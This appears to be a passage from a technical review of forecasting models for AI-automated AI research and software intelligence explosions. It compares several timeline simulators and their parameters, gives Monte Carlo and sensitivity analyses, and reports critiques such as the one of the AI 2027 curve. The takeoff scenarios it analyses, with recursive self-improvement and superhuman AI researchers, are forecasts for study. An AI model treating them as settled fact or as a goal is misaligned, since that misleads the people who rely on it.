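Algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. Each doubling of efficiency raises AI capability by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, a continuous rate of about 15% per point. The paper's estimate of the actual rate is about 9% per point, so a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the acceleration dies out.

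Even 9% is probably too high. It relies on a roughly fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported for its Claude Mythos Preview model, and Cunningham and colleagues think that gain is very likely exaggerated. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Over the same rise in capability, those gains would imply between 2% and 4.5% per point.

If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input roughly shows how much its research effort depends on that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite data implying that one extra point of capability is worth 15–30% more AI researchers. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI researchers would therefore have to account for at least half of all research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for this share but think it is still low. It may be rising quickly, since OpenAI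 reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The threshold also depends on r. If r is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from language-model papers, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, so 9% would be enough. But their estimate attributes gains to researchers that growing computing power made possible, so it is poorly suited to a calculation that counts computing power as part of research effort.

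Chan and colleagues accept that current gains are below the threshold. The two papers mostly describe different periods. In Chan and colleagues' model, doubling efficiency after full automation doubles research effort, while at present it raises research effort by at most 50%. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the feedback has been getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

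An acceleration could also be temporary. If two steps each use half of the computing power for training a model and AI learns to improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations because AI will probably help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster. For the same reason, AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at most other work. Predicting economic effects would then require a separate equation for those broader abilities.

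### Training time and data

The largest training runs can take three months or more, and the automated workforce does not improve until a new system is ready. In the continuous version of the calculation by Chan and colleagues, progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 15 months. (They add up nine whole doublings and get 17 months.) If the workforce instead stays the same for three months at a time while the remaining improvements keep getting harder to find, then with the same λ and β, the average pace within a generation first exceeds ten times the starting pace after just over three years.

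By then, efficiency would have risen about ten-million-fold, compared with about 370-fold in the continuous version. A ten-million-fold rise exceeds the lower end of the range given earlier for how far AI software could improve, so in some runs the software would reach its ceiling first. This is the minimum generation time that Ord describes, and it can matter long before infinite growth becomes an issue.

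Chan and colleagues say companies may be able to shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, and by using more efficient methods to reach a given capability with less training. If the workforce improved every month, the tenfold speed-up would come after about 22 months. Chan and colleagues do not know how far these methods can go. Some research problems also have to be solved in sequence, and Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel research could delay an explosion.

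Data could be another limit. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, developers increasingly have models attempt problems, then train them on the successful attempts. This method suits much of AI research, because a program can test whether a change makes training faster. It is harder to use in biology, where an experiment may take weeks and give a noisy result. Data shortages therefore seem more likely to hold back AI's abilities in other fields than to stop it from improving AI software.

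### Linking software, hardware and money

All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but AI could also help design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

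A simplified example with two sectors shows how this can happen. Let AI labour be software efficiency multiplied by hardware performance, and suppose that AI does all software research, with an r of 0.8. Software progress alone would slow down. Suppose also that r is 5 for hardware research, and that a 1% increase in AI labour raises hardware research effort by only 0.05%. Hardware then adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the strength of the loop, bringing the total to 1.05, which is just enough for both technologies to accelerate.

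In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. They find that tasks that are difficult to automate do not change this result if automation advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate, so it is hard to say whether real automation would be fast enough.

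The hardware and money loops are also slower than the software loop. A better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips and a company has installed them, which can take years. Money can arrive sooner, and a single AI company can use higher revenue to buy chips long before AI visibly affects the whole economy. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get most of their funding from investors, not revenue, so spending could fall if investors became less optimistic, even while the technology kept improving.

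Holding chips fixed is therefore a reasonable approximation for the year or two after AI research is automated. Over six years it would probably make the forecast too low, so the simulation should let the stock of chips grow, with a delay for designing, building and installing them.

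## Turning research effort into AI timelines: four simulators compared

Modellers can use the equations so far to project when AI software will become a thousand times more efficient, but not whether AI could then do a programmer's job. A timeline also needs a rule that links a level of effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) to an AI capability. The modeller runs the simulation until effective compute reaches that level and records the simulated date.

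This rule can matter as much as the growth equation. Suppose AI can replace a company's programmers once its time horizon is long enough. In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. Going from one month to 100 years takes about ten doublings, so the choice moves the date by almost three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months, or by six years if it doubles every seven.

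All four simulators turn research inputs into effective compute with some version of Jones's law, convert effective compute into a share of automated work, and let that automation affect later progress. Davidson and Epoch AI took the threshold for full automation from estimates about the human brain. The AI Futures forecasters took theirs from a benchmark trend, and Kwa started from a guess about how much AI research is already automated.

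### A threshold taken from the brain

Davidson's takeoff model (2023) grew out of Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Her median date for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Davidson kept this kind of threshold for training computation and added the effect of AI on AI research.

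The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes how Tom Davidson divided hardware and software research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute (training computation multiplied by software efficiency) must grow for AI to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. The share of tasks already automated, together with the computing power for experiments and for running AI workers, sets the research input. A growth equation turns that input into software efficiency, and the resulting effective compute determines the share of tasks automated in the next step.

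Davidson's median requirement for AGI was 10^36 computing operations, according to Epoch AI's paper *GATE* (2025). This is about 12 orders of magnitude more than Cotra's estimate of what a human brain performs in its first 30 years. The largest training run at the start of 2025 had already used about 50 times that brain estimate. The modeller therefore can't set the threshold from the brain estimate alone, and has to judge how much less efficiently AI learns than a person. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each order of magnitude in that judgement moves the projected AGI date by a year.

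With Davidson's own settings, the model gave AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With newer data, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

### An economy that chooses how much to invest

Epoch's GATE uses the same kind of threshold but calculates research spending inside the model. It has 38 inputs, not counting optional extensions, and starts in 2025. It applies Jones's law twice, once to hardware efficiency (the operations per year that a dollar buys) and once to software efficiency.

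Research effort is measured as spending for both hardware and software. Epoch's modellers started from the λ of about 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for Stockfish, and multiplied it by 0.35 because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending, which gives a λ of 0.14. With β at 0.077 for hardware and 0.32 for software, r is about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software. Doubling software spending therefore eventually yields less than half a doubling of efficiency.

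GATE also has a ceiling for each technology. It multiplies the growth rate by the share of the original distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude. If the ceiling for software is 10,000 times the 2025 level, this halves the growth rate by the time efficiency reaches 100 times that level. The ceiling factor used earlier in Jones's equation, 1 − A/K, would lower growth by only 1% at that point. The ceiling is very uncertain, and *GATE* gives a default of 10,000 in its table of inputs and 100,000 in the explanation below it.

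Software improvements apply to every existing chip, unlike hardware improvements, which apply only to new ones. Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year, and expanding the stock quickly is expensive. Under the default settings, adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times as much per unit as it would without bottlenecks in chip production, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much.

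The automation rule is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At the default settings:

- AI can do 10% of the tasks in the economy at the start.
- The share begins to rise when the largest training run reaches about 10^30.6 effective operations.
- Each further tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks, up to 100% at 10^36.5.
- Giving a system more computing power while it works can make up for a training run up to about 300 times too small, but each task then costs more.

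An imaginary planner, rather than the modeller, sets the path of investment. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides computing power between training new systems and running existing ones, to maximise the value of consumption over time, discounted at 5% a year. More automation raises output, which makes further investment more affordable and more worthwhile.

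The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE gives AGI in 2034 with median parameters. GATE's planner knows in advance how much computation full automation needs and counts every benefit of research, including those a company could not capture. Epoch's modellers warn that these assumptions could make progress substantially too fast. Users can correct for this by lowering the perceived return on research or by making the planner uncertain whether full automation is possible. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data, which could slow progress, and AI's improvements to technologies other than chips and software, which could speed it up. The model seems more useful for studying how investment would respond to automation than for predicting when automation will happen, because the date depends on the computation needed for full automation, whose stated range runs from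 10^33 to 10^41.

### Coding first, then research judgement

The AI Futures Model (December 2025) focuses on one leading AI company. It takes the forecasters' projections of the company's staff and computing power as inputs and represents its research as a series of experiments. Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments the company can run, while research taste determines how valuable each one is. These experiments raise software efficiency, with diminishing returns.

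The first threshold is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. Working in the present day with 5% of the company's computing power, it would be as productive on its own as all the human coders without AI. To estimate the effective compute this requires, the forecasters extend the relationship between effective compute and METR's time horizon, then judge what horizon such a system would have. Because the horizon depends on effective compute rather than the date, slower growth in chips delays the milestone and faster software research brings it forward.

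Automating coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but a shortage of computing power to run them soon limits the gain. Later progress therefore depends mainly on research taste. The second milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

Whether progress keeps accelerating after that depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than useful ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's median parameters, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. Growth in computing power adds to progress in both cases.

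Lifland and Kokotajlo each ran the model with their own parameters and then adjusted the result. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was late 2030 in the model. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and his adjusted 80% range ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030 and expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2031. He trusted the model less for the speed of later progress than for the date of the first milestone.

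### Kwa's eight inputs

With S for algorithmic efficiency, C for computing power, L for human researchers and f for the automated share of AI research, Kwa's equations for METR amount to

(dS/dt)/S = θ (L/(1−f))^a C^z S^(−β)

f/(1−f) = (C S/E)^v

The first equation is Jones's law with two inputs. When AI does 90% of the tasks, the same people can work on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much human labour. AI does its own tasks so quickly that they never delay the work. The second equation is the automation rule. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly the share rises from there towards 100%, which it never reaches.

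Kwa gives ranges for five of the eight inputs and a single value or path for the other three:

| Input | Published value | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Automated share in January 2026 | 25–50% | 37.5% |
| 1/v, slowness of automation | 1.5–4.2 | 2.85 |
| a + z, joint returns to labour and computing power | 0.8–1 | 0.9 |
| a/(a + z), labour's part of those returns | 0.12–0.35 | 0.235 |
| β, difficulty | 0.3–1 | 0.65 |
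| Growth of S in January 2026 | fivefold a year | – |
| Human researchers | double every year until 2029, then grow by 10% a year | – |
| Computing power | 2.6-fold a year until 2029; from 2030 the rate falls gradually from 2-fold to 1.25-fold in 2058 | – |

The automation rule alone shows how uncertain the threshold is. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation raises the ratio of automated to remaining tasks from 0.6 to 99, or 165-fold. With 1/v at the midpoint of its range, effective compute must grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. The factor is about 2,100 at the low end of the range and about two billion at the high end.

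### One run, year by year

The following run uses the midpoints and assumes that computing power doubles in 2029, which the published path does not specify. All quantities except the automated share are multiples of their January 2026 levels.

| Start of year | Human researchers | Computing power | Automated share | Research output | Software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 1 | 1 |
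| 2027 | 2 | 2.6 | 59% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 2028 | 4 | 6.8 | 77% | 6.2 | 19 |
| 2029 | 8 | 18 | 89% | 16 | 83 |
| 2030 | 8.8 | 35 | 94% | 30 | 300 |
| 2031 | 9.7 | 70 | 96.7% | 56 | 920 |
| 2032 | 10.6 | 137 | 98.2% | 103 | 2,600 |
| 2033 | 11.7 | 265 | 98.95% | 186 | 6,900 |
| 2034 | 12.9 | 504 | 99.4% | 332 | 18,000 |
| 2035 | 14.2 | 948 | 99.6% | 587 | 44,000 |

The run passes 99% around the end of January 2033. Kwa's median over many random runs is late 2032 in the summary of his note and mid-2032 further down. A run at the midpoints need not equal that median, but here it comes close. Its values for 2035 also fall within his projected ranges, which are a 300- to 3,000-fold rise in research output and at least a thousandfold rise in software efficiency. (The upper end for efficiency is ten million in the summary and a hundred million in the later list of results.)

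Software progress slows throughout this run, even though AI takes over nearly all of the work. Efficiency rises 4.6-fold in 2026 but only 2.5-fold in 2034, because growing difficulty outweighs the extra research output.

Automation also contributes much less than the headline suggests. Of the 587-fold rise in research output by 2035, computing power accounts for a factor of 112, human staff for 1.8, and further automation for 3. If AI's contribution to research stayed at its January 2026 level, the run would reach 99% only about nine months later than it otherwise would. Automation adds little because the exponent a on labour is just 0.21. Even at 99% automation, a hundred times as much labour per remaining task multiplies research output by only 100^0.21, or about 2.6. This multiplier ranges from 1.6 to 5 over the full ranges for a + z and labour's part of it.

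### The four models side by side

| Model | Parameters | Mainly from data | Mainly judged | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | – | Returns to hardware research | Effective compute for AGI, and the gap between 20% and 100% automation | AGI in 2040 |
| GATE, 2025 | 38 | Starting levels of output and spending; returns to research | Effective compute for full automation, shape of the automation rule, software ceiling | AGI in 2034 |
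| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 33 | Time-horizon trend | Horizon needed to replace coders, shape of the trend, research taste | Automated Coder in mid-2032 (Lifland) or 2030 (Kokotajlo), after adjustment |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 8 | Near-term growth of computing power | Most other inputs | More than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 |

The models' dates refer to different milestones. GATE's threshold covers every task in the economy, while an Automated Coder only has to write software for one company. In Kwa's model, people still do up to 1% of the research at the headline date. If two models give 2032 for different milestones, they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

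The four simulators also share much of their evidence, so agreement between them counts for less than agreement between four independent studies would. GATE took its threshold from Cotra and its returns to hardware research from Davidson. Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and describes his parameter values as basically educated guesses, drawn from other timelines models and asking around.

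### How the AI Futures forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. By then, the forecasters estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. In December, Kokotajlo had shown that with a purely exponential trend and his other settings unchanged, setting the doubling time to about four months moved the Automated Coder forecast from 2034 to 2030.

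In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two other ways of setting the threshold (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They were dissatisfied with the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

Their favourite alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

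Present uplift is the weakest of the three numbers. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4, while Kokotajlo used 1.04, from a METR study, as a rough lower bound. Starting from 1.04 with the same doubling time would delay the Automated Coder until spring 2030. Anthropic's surveys also imply that the excess doubled about every two months. The forecasters corrected this to about 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to other researchers. Employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, but this affects the doubling time only if their bias changes over time.

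The other new method uses revenue. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company sells instead of using for research.

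All three methods gave similar dates, and the medians became only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo found this mildly reassuring because he had guessed the parameters without calculating the results. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, which also share the model's projections of effective compute. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing his inputs for it.

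The forecasters also made two changes to how they model progress after coding is automated. The model now includes the training run that a company needs before new software improves its leading system, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. After seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation, Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters clarified that their dates assume development as fast as technically possible, without a deliberate slowdown.

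A much larger revision followed in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Before METR's estimate, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. In December 2025, Lifland had given only a 10% chance of an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, by mid-2027.

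The new input also conflicts with the midpoint run of Kwa's model. In that run, AI does about 56% of research tasks by November 2026 and raises research output only about 1.2-fold. A 1.7-fold speed-up would require 92% automation, which the run doesn't reach until mid-2029. If METR's estimate is right, either automation has advanced much faster than Kwa assumed or research depends more on labour than his ranges allow.

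But the estimate comes from a single company and has a wide range. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will last. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, the tasks AI completes in real work are much shorter than such forecasts project. The November forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusion.

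### Simple and detailed models

Kwa thinks detailed models can be more accurate, and that the subject is complex enough to require some detail. But he objects that extra parameters make a model harder to understand, more sensitive to its assumptions and easier to overfit. A reader can reproduce a run of his model in a spreadsheet and see within a few minutes that most of the growth in research output comes from computing power rather than automation, which would be much easier to miss in a model with 33 parameters.

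Kwa's simplifications shift the forecast in different directions. He assumes that no research task can substitute for another, which delays progress, while the AI Futures Model allows slight substitution (σ of about 0.33). He also sets σ between labour and computing power at 1, which speeds progress up, while the AI Futures median is about 0.87. One reason he gives for this choice is that the ratio of computing power to labour changes only 10- to 100-fold during the forecast, too little for the difference in σ to matter much.

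Omitting research taste is more serious, and is why Kwa limits his model to timelines. The AI Futures Model is better suited to what happens afterward, but its results depend on estimates of taste based on little data.

Detail can also expose mistakes. In their previous model, used for the AI 2027 scenario, the forecasters implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder. Correcting this and other errors in how the model handled automation before coding is fully automated moved the date by about two years. But that assumption came from omitting one parameter, β, which Kwa's eight-input model includes. Including the few most important effects seems to matter more than the number of parameters.

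Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. By a wall he means that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a major new method, and companies run out of useful ways to spend more. In his own model, slower growth in computing power is enough to miss that date. If computing power in the midpoint run grows by 25% a year from 2029, instead of nearly doubling each year, the run reaches 99% automation at the start of 2038. If computing power stops growing in 2029, the run gets there in the 2070s. He spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on its exact dates, but the dependence on computing power comes from the small exponent on labour and would remain at any value of that exponent within his ranges.

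## Running many simulations and finding which assumptions decide the result

A single run with every input at the midpoint of its range gives one date, but doesn't show how much other reasonable inputs would change it. A Monte Carlo simulation shows the spread of results, and the same runs can show which inputs cause most of that spread.

### Setting up the draws

The modeller first gives each uncertain input a range and a distribution. The choice of distribution matters most when the range covers several orders of magnitude. If an input lies between 1 and 100, a uniform distribution puts 91% of the draws above 10, while a log-uniform distribution, which draws evenly on a logarithmic scale, puts half of them there.

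The modeller then decides which inputs vary together. For example, it is better to draw r and λ and calculate β from them than to draw λ and β separately, as explained earlier.

In each run, the program draws one value for every unknown constant and keeps it until the run ends. It should redraw only chance events at each step. If it also drew a new β every simulated year, high and low values would mostly cancel within a run, and the spread of results across runs would be much too narrow.

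A good summary of the results gives the median, an interval, and the share of runs that never reach the milestone. The average is less useful for dates because a few runs that take centuries can dominate it.

### Tadepalli's 200,000 draws

Tadepalli follows this procedure to find out how often his model produces a software intelligence explosion. As explained earlier, his efficiency returns and capability returns must both exceed 1. If past growth was steady, two formulas give them:

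- efficiency returns = efficiency growth / staff growth
- capability returns = (tail index × software share × time-horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × staff growth)

The top of the second formula is the rate at which the human-only share of research tasks shrinks. All growth rates are continuous.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | log-normal |
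| Growth of research staff per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | log-normal |
| Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | uniform |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | log-uniform |
| σ, substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | uniform |

A short program is enough to repeat the exercise:

```
import numpy as np
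rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
n = 200_000
def logu(a, b):
    return np.exp(rng.uniform(np.log(a), np.log(b), n))

eff   = rng.lognormal(np.log(0.92), 0.40, n)
staff = logu(0.64, 1.15)
hor   = rng.lognormal(np.log(1.93), 0.104, n)
soft  = rng.uniform(0.31, 0.71, n)
tail  = logu(0.52, 1.87)
sigma = rng.uniform(0, 0.83, n)

r_eff = eff / staff
r_cap = tail * soft * hor / ((1 - sigma) * staff)
print(np.mean((r_eff > 1) & (r_cap > 1)))
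```

Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49% of draws. Only the capability returns are high enough in 37%, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |

The median capability returns are much lower than the baseline because the baseline values of σ and the tail index are well above the middle of their ranges. Looking only at the baseline would therefore make this condition seem safer than it is.

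Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently, although staff growth affects both ratios. Some of the other inputs are probably correlated too. For example, he calculates the software share from an estimate of algorithmic progress, so the share should be higher in runs where efficiency grows quickly. These correlations can't change the headline result very much, because if the two conditions hold in 56% and 85% of draws, both must hold in between 41% and 56% of draws, however the inputs are related.

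### Why 49% of draws is not a 49% chance

With 200,000 draws, chance shifts the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point. This precision is misleading because the result depends on the ranges sampled. Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence.

The share of runs that produce an explosion changes greatly under other defensible assumptions. He sets the top of the range for staff growth at 1.15, a figure that also counts growth in computing power for experiments. An explosion occurs in only about a fifth of runs if they all use that value, but in nearly all runs if they use the 23% annual growth of research and engineering staff across the whole sector.

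The efficiency input has a similar problem. Tadepalli averages four estimates and also averages the widths of their intervals, which leaves out most of the disagreement between the estimates. One of them, 0.09 a year, is so far below the resulting range that the program will practically never draw it. With that estimate alone, explosions almost never occur, while with the estimate from prices alone they occur in about 64% of runs. If each run instead picks one of the four at random, using his weights, the share is again about 50%, but it now combines estimates that usually lead to explosions with ones that almost never do.

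The 49% share also depends on the equations being right. Tadepalli's model leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing research directions, which could cause one. Suppose a forecaster thinks the equations have a 60% chance of being adequate, and that an explosion has a 49% chance if they are and a 10% chance if they are not. The forecaster's overall probability of an explosion is then 0.6 × 49% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 33%.

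### Sobol indices

A **Sobol index** measures how much of the uncertainty about a result would disappear if the modeller learned the exact value of one input. For a yes-or-no result that occurs in a share p of runs, the uncertainty is the variance, p(1 − p). This is largest, at 0.25, when the result occurs in half of the runs.

Suppose half of the runs explode, so the variance across all runs is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose also that one input divides the runs into two equal groups, with explosions in 10% of one and 90% of the other. The variance within each group is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Learning the input therefore removes 0.16 of the original 0.25, or 64%, so its index is 0.64.

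In Tadepalli's simulation, efficiency growth has an index of 0.45. This means that if we keep the efficiency growth from a run that ended in an explosion and redraw everything else, the new run will also explode about 72% of the time, compared with 49% if efficiency growth made no difference. Practically none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth explode, while 85% of the fastest fifth do.

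Staff growth has an index of 0.11, and the other four inputs have indices of 0.02 or less. Learning the five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 24% of the uncertainty. The remaining 31% comes from combinations of inputs. For example, efficiency growth of 0.9 is fast enough if staff grow by 0.8 a year but not if they grow by 1.0, so a modeller has to know both.

Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency progress would be the most valuable data for judging whether an explosion is plausible. That follows within his model, but an input's sensitivity index depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs as well as on the equations. Time-horizon growth has an index of almost zero, partly because its range is narrow and partly because the capability condition usually holds anyway. Any input held fixed has an index of zero, and inputs left out of the model have no index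 at all. We therefore can't use the indices to tell whether measuring efficiency is more valuable than measuring how badly researchers need computing power for experiments.

### How fast and how large an explosion could be

Tadepalli's result concerns whether progress eventually keeps accelerating. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden ask how much progress would fit into a year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Their runs start when AI has fully automated AI research. Four inputs determine what happens next:

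- how much faster software progress becomes at that moment
- the returns to research effort, r, for which Tadepalli lists a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6
- how strongly parallel work overlaps
- how far software can improve before it reaches its ceiling, from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years into the same time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace of hardware and software combined, or roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute. Software alone would therefore have to improve about a thousandfold in the first case and ten-billion-fold in the second.

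These are about 10 and 33 doublings. The table shows how large the initial speed-up must be for them to happen within twelve months, assuming software efficiency doubled every six months before automation.

| Later doublings | Speed-up needed for three years of progress | Speed-up needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes 5% longer than the last | 6.3× | 40× |
| All take equally long | 5× | 16.5× |
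| Each takes 5% less time than the last | 4× | 8.2× |

The three-year result depends mostly on the initial speed-up and can occur even if progress slows afterwards. The ten-year result is much more sensitive to r and also requires a high ceiling. If the ceiling is drawn uniformly from between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude, 40% of runs reach it before making ten years of progress. Raising the top of that range would therefore increase the chance of the largest explosions but have little effect on the three-year figure.

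Davidson and Houlden cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what a million-fold gain in software could mean. A company might go from 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

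### A curve that fixes the date

A wide spread of Monte Carlo results can hide how much the model's equation determines the answer. One example is the earlier timelines model that the AI Futures forecasters published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company builds superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

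The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time horizon until it is long enough for such a system. The forecasters gave a 45% weight to a faster-than-exponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 10% to a slowing curve, and the rest to an exponential. With their median first doubling time of 4.5 months, the infinitely many doublings on the accelerating curve take a total of 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

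In June 2025, a physicist writing as titotal criticised this curve because it becomes infinite on the same date whatever the time horizon is today. The table shows the effect for a target horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, without any speed-up from AI research.

| Starting horizon | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 58 months | 34 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 220 months | 45 months |

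On the accelerating curve, the starting horizon and the target hardly affect the result. Making the starting horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the target by only 11 months, compared with more than 13 years on the exponential. Making the target a thousand times longer adds about seven months, compared with about 45 on the exponential. At the median doubling time, 45% of the runs were therefore certain to reach any required horizon within 45 months.

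### The forecasters' replies and corrections

The forecasters replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is. If the horizon were 15 nanoseconds today, doublings would have to be much slower now and take 4.5 months only once the horizon had reached 15 minutes. Under this rule, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

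This reply deals with the nanosecond example. For smaller errors in the starting point, the difference is modest, because halving the starting horizon delays the target by five months under their rule and by about one month without it. But the reply doesn't change the forecast from the actual starting point, which still reaches any horizon within 45 months.

They also give two reasons for the shape of the curve. First, an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential if such an AI is possible. Second, very long tasks depend heavily on the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 years should be easier than going from one minute to two.

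The first argument is reasonable, but it leaves open when the acceleration begins. Lifland tried to estimate this from his experience of coding. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. A single fixed percentage therefore doesn't match his intuitions, but he found no equally simple curve that fitted them better. The forecasters nevertheless think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than a 45% chance.

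titotal also ran the model backwards and found a second problem. The forecasters estimated that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and would speed it up by a factor of 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed. Between these points the program raised the whole factor by a constant percentage, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to apply the percentage only to the excess over 1, which gives 1.87. Before the starting date, the published version produced factors below 1, as if AI had once slowed research down.

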